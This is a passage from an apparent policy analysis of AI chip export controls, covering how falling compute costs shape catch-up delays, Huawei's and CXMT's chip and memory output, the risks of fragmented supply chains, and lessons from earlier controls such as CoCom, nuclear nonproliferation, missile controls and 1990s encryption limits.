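Budgets can also grow. If a buyer's budget doubles each year while costs fall by a factor of 3, the buyer will catch up as fast as one with a fixed budget whose costs fall by a factor of 6. But money may not be the only obstacle, and a buyer who lacks skilled engineers could wait longer than the formula predicts.

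### What if the control changes the pace?

The most doubtful assumption is that a control doesn't change g. Chip controls could lower it by keeping buyers on old hardware. If an ability costs 100 times what a buyer can afford, then without controls, at g = 4.5, the buyer waits about 3.1 years. If a control raises the cost tenfold and also lowers g to 3 by cutting the buyer off from better chips, the wait grows to 6.3 years. The added delay of 3.2 years is about twice what the simple formula gives.

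Buyers with few chips may also gain less from new algorithms. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that some innovations improve efficiency more in larger training runs, and that these account for most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training. One experiment compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern continues, developers limited to small runs by controls could gain much less from the same published research than developers with more computing power.

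However, the researchers' largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and they extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Innovations also differ in how much they depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes innovations ranging from modest changes up to the transformer itself, which it credits with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Better training data may help small developers too, and nobody knows how much of the recent progress came from data.

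Other forces could push g up. Developers who can't get enough chips have a strong reason to use each one better, and if they publish what they learn, others under the same controls benefit too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that AI systems may be able to automate algorithmic research relatively early, because it is mostly intellectual work. A restriction on followers wouldn't slow such progress among the leaders, and followers could still learn from the leaders' papers and models. The delays in the table are therefore best used as rough guides for comparing controls, not as predictions of when a particular group will get a particular ability.

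### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Falling costs don't necessarily let followers catch up with the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because that level costs less. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the same money. The same improvement that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the largest company train a better one.

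Pilz and colleagues give an example with three developers: a frontier company, a smaller company and an individual. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with a certain ability. As efficiency improves, the frontier company can afford it first, then the smaller company and finally the individual. By then, the frontier company has more advanced models. Dangerous abilities spread in the same order, so Pilz and colleagues want the largest developers to test for them and warn governments early.

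The delay formula also gives the size of a lead. If a leader spends 100 times as much on training as a follower and their methods are equally good, the follower is ln 100 ÷ ln g years behind. That is 4.2 years at g = 3, but only 1.7 at g = 16. The leader can extend the gap by increasing its spending faster or by keeping its best methods secret. The follower can shorten it by learning from the leader's models, which helps explain why open models trail closed ones by months rather than years.

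Leads can also fade when performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times as many chips gains almost nothing on that task. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader may still dominate such a market, for example because customers don't want to switch.

### When does a lead protect?

A control that raises a rival's costs tenfold keeps the rival about 2.1 years behind at g = 3, for as long as the control works. But if a group needs only a fixed level of ability to be dangerous, the same control delays it once, by about 2.1 years. After that, the group has the ability, no matter how far ahead the leader is.

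A lead in AI is most useful where the outcome depends on who is better. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a trader with a tiny speed advantage can take the whole profit. Some military contests are similar, such as hiding submarines from an enemy trying to find them. A state with the better model may keep its advantage there even as both sides improve.

A lead in AI can also help defenders against weaker attackers if they use it in time. A company with the newest model can search its own software for flaws before criminals get a model good enough to find them. It can also run many more copies than the criminals can, which would help even if both sides' models were equally good. But the search protects the company only if it repairs the flaws it finds.

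A fixed capability threshold matters more in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. People can't update their immune systems the way a developer can update software in a day. Controls can still postpone such a threat, and Sytsma would use the delay to restrict the other things an attacker needs.

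Measuring only the capability gap between actors can hide this danger. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding open weights, calls the gap between privileged and poorer actors a "capability moat". Publishing the weights can narrow this gap and still increase the total risk, because attackers of every kind gain ability. Whether people end up safer depends on how effectively each group uses its new ability to cause harm or prevent it. A government could also keep a wide lead over its rivals while a growing number of small groups reached a dangerous threshold.

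Some dangerous abilities may not need a frontier model. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction model, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. Similar tools could one day help someone design a biological weapon. At the 30 percent efficiency assumed earlier for GPT-4, a single H100 could perform that many operations in about four days, so limits on large chip purchases would not prevent such training.

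## Do controls create a rival supply chain?

A control on American chips delays a buyer for less time if the buyer can get similar chips elsewhere, and the control may help create that alternative supplier. When the United States bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, Chinese companies have to buy more from domestic makers. Those sales pay for better factories and designs, and the makers may eventually have chips to offer other buyers the United States refuses.

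A guaranteed market is valuable because chipmakers learn mostly by making chips. They measure their progress by yield, the share of chips that work. If two factories spend the same amount on every chip they make, but one has a 20 percent yield and the other 70 percent, each working chip costs the first factory 3.5 times as much. Engineers raise the yield by tracing the faults in one batch after another, so somebody has to pay for many bad batches, which few customers would do if they could buy from Nvidia.

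Software improves with use too. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software, and CANN, Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips, is years behind. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Huawei learns what to fix from each failure, and the controls push more work onto its chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

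### What China was already doing

China was building its own chip industry before the controls of October 2022. CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM (ordinary computer memory), was founded in 2016 and had 2 percent or less of the world market in 2021, according to the Russian outlet CNews. Huawei released CANN, its software for programming its AI chips, in 2018. The state's main chip investment fund accounts for close to $100 billion of the country's spending on AI chip production, according to CNAS.

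Some of this early work was still a response to American pressure, because Huawei has been under separate US trade restrictions since May 2019. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in 2025 that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). In September 2026 he said that China could not let others decide whether to sell it chips and had to aim for complete self-sufficiency.

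The Chinese government also keeps Nvidia out. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had made for China, according to a Financial Times report cited in TRT World's *Huawei unveils new tech for AI as US imposes curbs*. The US made it easier to license sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, but in May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had no share of the Chinese market. He blamed American controls and said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, as eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. The regulator's order suggests that Chinese policy is also partly responsible.

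CXMT also made most of its money outside a protected AI market. It made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, so nearly all of that profit must have come from ordinary memory, whose prices have soared. The worldwide memory boom is therefore paying for much of CXMT's effort to learn to make HBM.

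### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million. Epoch built its estimate from the memory available for each kind of chip:

| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably a slower type than HBM, which CXMT could supply |
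| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of Epoch's total is Huawei's reported target for the 950PR, so the total's agreement with Huawei's own expectation is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems.

The 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's annual output equals about two weeks of Nvidia's. Even at the top of Epoch's range, Huawei's output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's. The 950DT, the better of the two new chips, does about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. These figures are based on the chips' specifications, and Huawei's weaker software probably widens the gap in practice.

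Huawei's chips are also poor value for most work. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much raw arithmetic per dollar and about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. If Epoch's $20,000 figure predates the increase, the B300 now offers about 5.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

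The processors depend on SMIC, China's largest foundry. It makes the 950 series without EUV machines, on a process that fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Yields are lowest for large chips, because each is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch's illustration, a process that yields 70 percent on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield 12 percent on one of 800 square millimetres.

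Huawei has adapted by using smaller processors. Each 950 chip joins two processors of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C used two of about 665. At the defect rate in Epoch's illustration, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18 percent to 35 percent. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC. SMIC reportedly aims to increase its output at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

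### The memory shortage

For now, memory limits Huawei more than processors do. A disassembled Huawei 910C contained high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile in 2026. About a third of the AI chips counted as Chinese in the table (510,000 of 1.5 million) need foreign memory.

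CXMT is trying to fill the gap. In late October, two people familiar with its plans said it would start producing HBM3E even though only 20 to 30 percent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix (Reuters, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). One of them said limited production would begin within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, are trying it out.

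CXMT has missed such dates before. It had hoped to mass-produce the older HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but in April it was still ordering only enough materials for samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. This makes Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look high. Each chip needs four stacks, so Huawei would have needed nearly a million working stacks from companies that were not yet producing in volume.

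Supply should grow quickly from this low base. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese memory. That would be only 1 percent of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia will have grown too. Epoch's most optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 is 12 to 18 million.

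### Who buys the chips?

Nobody has published reliable figures for the Chinese market. Xu thinks Ascend outsells Nvidia in China but gave no data, according to a Reuters report carried in Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Huang's figure of zero can only describe Nvidia's lawful sales, because smugglers were still bringing its chips into the country. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

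Domestic chips can also make up a large share of new sales without doing a large share of the work. China's leading developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones more for running finished models, and analysts told the Associated Press much the same (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). Xu expects many developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (The Straits Times, *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*), which is half of Epoch's estimate for all 950DTs in 2026.

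Huawei is not exporting AI chips in quantity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Xu said in September that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, though it supplies small numbers to some countries where demand is strong. It has looked at Malaysia and Egypt as markets, and Beijing backs a campaign to sell Chinese technology overseas. Export-control officials say a product has "foreign availability" when buyers can get a comparable one from suppliers outside the control. Frontier AI chips have very little foreign availability today.

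A barred buyer with modest needs is a different matter, because Huawei does not have to rival Nvidia to supply one. On the BIS measure of processing performance, a 950DT scores about 8,000:

1,000 trillion operations a second × 8 bits = 8,000

12,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1,500 chips

So 1,500 of these chips, a thousandth of Huawei's estimated output for the year, would reach the limit that BIS set for remote access in November. Such chips stay out of a sanctioned government's hands today mostly because of Chinese demand and Chinese policy, which the US government does not control.

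### Do the controls speed it up?

Huang has a commercial reason to say the controls built up his competitor, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Epoch, which thinks the controls have made it far harder for Huawei to compete, says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. So without the ban, at least some of the money now going to Huawei would have gone to Nvidia, unless Beijing had forbidden the purchases.

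Defenders of the controls reply that China meant to replace foreign chips anyway, and that the controls slow this down. Chinese policy before 2022 supports the first claim. So does the example of hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked chips directly. Chinese companies can still lawfully buy most of the important foreign machines for it, and the Dutch maker Besi's sales to China have surged. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own machine in March 2026 without waiting for a ban, though it may have expected one.

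The controls push in opposite directions, though both sides tend to treat them as one policy. The ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while the limits on HBM and chipmaking equipment reduce the number Huawei can supply. As long as Huawei has more orders than it can fill, extra demand raises its prices more than its output, so the chip ban is probably adding few Chinese chips now. Higher prices can still pay for expansion, although memory costs take some of the money. Once CXMT can make enough HBM, a protected market will help Huawei much more.

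Washington could let Nvidia sell chips to China while keeping the limits on equipment and memory. That would take customers from Huawei, but it would also give China the computing power that the chip ban is meant to deny it. The approach would work only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy the chips.

The equipment limits also steer Chinese engineers towards technology that remains uncontrolled. Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding to stack one layer of processor on another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. It says the first phone chip made this way fits in 54 percent more transistors. AI chips are larger and much hotter, and Huawei does not expect to use the method in them until 2030. Epoch expects Nvidia to stack more advanced layers two years earlier.

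For the rest of this decade, the evidence on how much Huawei can make favours defenders of the controls. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huang's warning is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese factories will have had years of paying customers.

### Why several suppliers are harder to police

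Supply chain fragmentation is the replacement of one concentrated supply chain with several that no single government can control. If a sole supplier catches and refuses 90 percent of suspicious orders, a suspicious buyer has a 10 percent chance of getting the chips. With five equally careful suppliers deciding independently, a buyer who tries them all has a 41 percent chance. Real suppliers may do worse, because the buyer becomes more desperate with each refusal. A seller that asks hard questions can also lose honest customers to one that doesn't.

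BIS would also know less about the trade. Its November rule relies on sellers to collect records from data centres, and the proposed location checks rely on software from the chip designer. Huawei has no reason to send BIS monthly reports. If SMIC used American machinery to make a chip, Washington could claim authority over the chip under the foreign direct product rules. But it would first have to find out about the sale, and then persuade a government that might have approved of the sale to cooperate.

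Persuasion works now because countries have few alternatives to American chips. Malaysia promised to comply with the November rule partly because it needs those chips for the data centres it is building. If Huawei could supply enough chips for those data centres at a reasonable price, a threat to withhold Nvidia's would have less effect, and Malaysia could use each supplier's offer to bargain with the other.

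Chatham House sees a similar problem when countries act alone, because circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between their rules. It cites the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers have reportedly helped to grow despite regional export controls. But it also favours spreading digital infrastructure across like-minded countries, arguing that a system is harder to circumvent or bring down when no single actor controls every layer. Having several suppliers does protect users if one fails or cuts them off, but it makes circumvention harder only if the suppliers' governments enforce much the same rules.

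China could enforce some controls on its own supply chain. Its proposed controls on AI technology show that it does not want dangerous AI capabilities to spread to everyone. Two supply chains, each watched by its own government, would still be easier to police than ten. But this would do little to keep chips from a state that Beijing supports.

### National AI programmes

Many governments now want AI of their own. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure behind frontier models, and British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock are planning what they call a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI also lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Sarvam in South Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa, and Falcon and ALLaM in the Middle East. Most of these are much smaller projects than a frontier model.

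The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans for hardware. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If they were all B300s, one year's imports would have the computing power of 1 to 1.75 million H100s, more than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Saudi Arabia's agreements with American companies included over $80 billion in investment across the two countries.

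These programmes mostly add customers to the existing supply chain. They put chips in more countries and under more laws, which gives inspectors more places to visit, but the chips still come from American designers and Taiwanese factories. CNAS wants Washington to encourage this. Its proposal would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies but still offer partners computing power, though somewhat less, so that they have less reason to look for another supplier. However, this would put more chips abroad that somebody could divert or rent out.

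RUSI expected the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to increase demand for independence. The suspension's effect is hard to separate from a push for independence that had already begun. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT in February, and CNAS had noted in 2025 that close American allies were calling for computing power from non-American suppliers. The suspension gave supporters of national programmes a much better argument, but nobody seems to have measured how much extra money or how many more customers it brought them.

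RUSI also doubts that such programmes will bring real independence. A British model running on British servers would keep working under an order like the one in June, but it would not help if Washington refused a licence for the next generation of chips.

### China's rare-earth controls

China can use export licences too. It dominates the production of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as the strong magnets in electric motors. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export some of them, and Fortune (2025) reported two months later that the rule was disrupting supplies, especially for carmakers. The US Commerce Secretary joined trade talks with China in London that June, which Fortune took as a possible sign that the US would negotiate over its own export controls.

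A threat like that can weaken the chip controls without any smuggling, if Washington relaxes them to keep car factories running. But the threat has the same drawback for Beijing as the chip ban has for Washington, because each delayed licence gives foreign manufacturers and their governments a reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China, even if the metal costs more at first.

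## How well did earlier controls on dual-use technology work?

Controls on AI chips are only four years old, but governments have restricted other dual-use technologies since the 1940s. The table compares five cases. Its estimates of delay are rough because no one can know how quickly the technologies would have spread without the controls.

| Case | What governments controlled | Who cooperated | Delay | What weakened or ended the controls |
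|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Military and dual-use goods for the Soviet bloc | The United States, most of NATO and Japan | Perhaps two to five years in electronics | Exceptions and evasion, then the end of the Cold War |
| Nuclear technology, since the 1940s | Bomb material and the equipment to make it | Most supplier states | Decades for some states; most never built a bomb | Better manufacturing tools and black-market sellers |
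| Missiles, since 1987 | Long-range missiles, large drones and their parts | Seven states at first, later 35 | Long for some buyers, short for others | Sellers outside the group |
| Encryption, until 2000 | Products with long secret keys | Some allies, loosely | Little for anyone determined | Copying, foreign products and online shopping |
| Commercial satellites, 1999–2014 | Satellites and their parts, treated as weapons | Few besides the United States | Unknown | European satellites without American parts |

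### CoCom and the Soviet computing lag

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) tried to keep Western computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools from the Soviet Union and its allies. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom can teach about controls on China, notes that CoCom was an informal agreement and never became a treaty.

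The Soviet Union stayed behind in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares when American and Soviet makers first delivered equivalent civilian products, and puts the Soviets at least three years behind in internal memory, four to six in microprocessors and more than ten in fast disk storage. The gap in output was far wider. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet factories made 100 to 1,000 times fewer.

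It is much harder to say how much of this lag CoCom caused. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about 2 to 5 years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet spying and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. But the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) estimated that the Soviets were still 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and found no sign that they were catching up.

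Many of the causes lay inside the Soviet Union. The CIA blamed production quotas, managers who had no reason to take risks, and secrecy that left engineers repeating each other's work. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a type that resists radiation, and abandoned the technology in its own business the same year. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but because the Soviet metal was poor, it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5 percent of capacity.

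*Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Years later, a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand.

*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) points out that the gap did not close after Washington relaxed its controls in 1969, or after it tightened them ten years later. The paper found little evidence that controls had been the main cause of the gap. The National Academies panel even suspected that relying on Western equipment, much of it outdated, had widened the gap.

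Still, foreign technology had some value to a planned economy. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) reports an estimate that the productivity gap would have been over 13 percent larger without industrial espionage by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. If stolen technology helped East Germany that much, losing access to lawful imports probably hurt the Soviet bloc too.

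ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". That is fair if the aim was to keep the West ahead, but the West might have stayed ahead without the controls. The evidence supports little more than a few years' delay in electronics. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology, so controls may not delay China even that long.

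### Eight milling machines

CoCom's most famous failure was a 1981 deal in which Japan's Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a submarine propeller 30 feet across, moving along nine axes at once. NATO tracked Soviet submarines by their noise, and a more precisely cut propeller is quieter.

CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian power facility, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and said they were for the two-axis model. Four smaller milling machines followed under a 1983 deal, disguised as drilling machines. Officials approved exports based on false paperwork, much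 as prosecutors say Supermicro approved the sale of servers bound for China.

Once some companies ignored export controls, competitors that obeyed them lost business. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Norwegian police later found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

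The punishment came late. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more. A Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives only over later shipments of parts and software. The three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sales had already passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy vary too widely to be of much use, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

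Eight machines could matter this much because each could make propellers for years. The National Academies panel called such goods "keystone equipment". It thought losing a few units of most other products would have little military significance, since having an example of a product is usually not enough to copy it.

CoCom's members never managed to keep to a short list of controlled goods. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Members also kept asking for exceptions, which reached thousands a year during the 1970s. One American exception let the Soviets buy precision grinders for ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of their missiles.

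CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each decide for itself what to export.

### Who can build a centrifuge?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, eighty years after the first test. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes this to a strong system of treaties, inspections and intelligence. But scholars disagree about whether the other states couldn't build a bomb or chose not to.

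The argument is mostly about the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium needed for a bomb from the heavier, more common kind. American officials were already worried about it around 1960. According to the National Security Archive, West German and Dutch engineers were openly developing centrifuges for commercial use, and Brazil had bought several.

The worry that centrifuge technology would spread was justified. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, along with his knowledge of the suppliers. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan was also running a black-market network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya and had parts made in countries such as Malaysia. The network collapsed after Western governments intercepted a shipment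 to Libya in October 2003.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that almost any state can now build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. The machine's requirements haven't changed, but ordinary workshops have improved enormously. Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the remaining difficulty is running a research programme, which Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed to do.

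In Carnegie's *Parsing Hype* (2010), Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who have both written books on the nuclear trade, say that states seeking a bomb rarely develop their programmes alone. This doesn't really contradict Kemp, who asks what states could do rather than what they did. A government that could build its own centrifuge might still buy a design to save several years. But buying one doesn't guarantee success. Libya bought from Khan and never got a working enrichment plant.

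If so many states could build a bomb, inability doesn't explain why so few have tried recently. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Brown University. He credits a 1976 American policy that made military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb. In work published in 2014, he found that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes even though both faced serious threats.

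Kemp similarly argues that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but not weapons because they had more to gain from good relations with other countries. So he and Miller disagree less than it appears. Kemp's evidence counts against denying states the technology, while Miller's supports changing what they want. However, the threat of sanctions works only under certain conditions. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) stresses that a country must believe it can avoid the sanctions by complying, a condition that governments often overlook.

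### Does civilian nuclear aid lead to weapons?

In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann reported that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. The same year, Kroenig blamed a narrower category he called sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs and enrichment plants. If Fuhrmann is right, selling an ordinary power reactor carries a risk, but if only sensitive aid matters, suppliers can keep selling reactors as long as they refuse to sell enrichment equipment.

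The main difficulty is telling whether nuclear aid contributes to the spread of weapons. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors, so aid and weapons could go together even if the aid made no difference. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, from 2017, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that such a programme adds technical skill but also draws attention from abroad and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

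Neither side has many cases to work with, because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which gave them up. Reclassifying two or three countries can therefore change a result. The evidence against sensitive aid is more convincing, partly because it is easy to see how an enrichment plant helps a state make a bomb.

### Successes that leave no trace

Miller's work also shows a selection problem in judging any control. Sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way. But leaders who expected sanctions to hurt may never have started one, and those cases don't appear in a list of sanctions imposed.

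Suppose ten governments consider building a weapon. Eight trade heavily with the United States, and the threat of sanctions deters them. The other two are already isolated, so they go ahead, and the sanctions that follow don't stop them. A historian who looked only at those two would conclude that sanctions had failed every time, although the threat of them had deterred the other eight.

Export controls have the same problem. Court records cover smugglers who were caught, but not people who decided smuggling was too risky. Controls are also aimed at the most determined buyers, who will put up with expense and trouble that would discourage other buyers. Richard Mueller, a West German who supplied the Soviet Union, reportedly had more than 75 front companies at one time. In 1983 he tried to send it seven advanced American computers, and Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the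 shipment. His case shows that a rich state could get around CoCom, but not how many smaller buyers gave up.

The same reasoning could defend almost any policy, since its supporters can credit it for every weapon that nobody built. Miller avoids this problem by predicting which countries should hold back and when, and then checking. Julia MacDonald, reviewing his later book in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, found his emphasis on sanctions "convincing". But other things changed in the same years, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty coming into force in 1970. Many of the countries keenest on a bomb had also begun work before the American policy existed.

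### Missiles and the sellers outside the group

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime. Members agreed to refuse almost all sales of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to look carefully at sales of parts. The group has grown to 35 members, but it has no treaty and no way to punish a member that breaks the rules.

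The best-known success of the Missile Technology Control Regime was the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s under American pressure. In 1993 the United States also persuaded Russia not to teach India how to make cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel. India did not successfully fly a rocket with its own cryogenic engine until January 2014. But those engines were for launching satellites, and they suit missiles poorly because the fuel is hard to store. India had already tested its Agni missile, which uses other fuels, in 1989. The controls may therefore have delayed India's space programme more than its missiles.

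North Korea did the most to undermine the regime. It obtained Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt, learned to copy them and sold missiles to countries including Iran and Pakistan. Ellis (2001) concluded in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that traditional controls hardly affected newer suppliers of this kind, though the controls sometimes slowed a programme or made it more expensive.

Members can also lose sales to non-members. The United States refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern partners, partly because of the regime's limits, and China, which isn't a member, sold them its own. The United States began interpreting the limits more loosely in 2020. The regime probably did most to restrain countries that needed Western suppliers or American goodwill, and it did little to restrain those that could buy from North Korea.

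### Why Washington gave up on encryption

For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The usual limit was 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. There are 65,536 times fewer 40-bit keys, so the same machine could have found one in seconds.

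People who wanted stronger encryption had little trouble getting it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. His supporters later printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption.

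By the late 1990s the limit was mainly costing American companies sales and leaving their foreign customers less secure, just as people were starting to bank and shop online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a license to export encryption code violated freedom of speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of strong encryption to most customers after a technical review.

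The old limit probably slowed the use of strong encryption in everyday products, which would have suited intelligence agencies that wanted to read ordinary messages. It also did lasting damage, because many websites kept supporting the weak export keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make some secure connections use them.

### Did satellite rules cost American companies their market?

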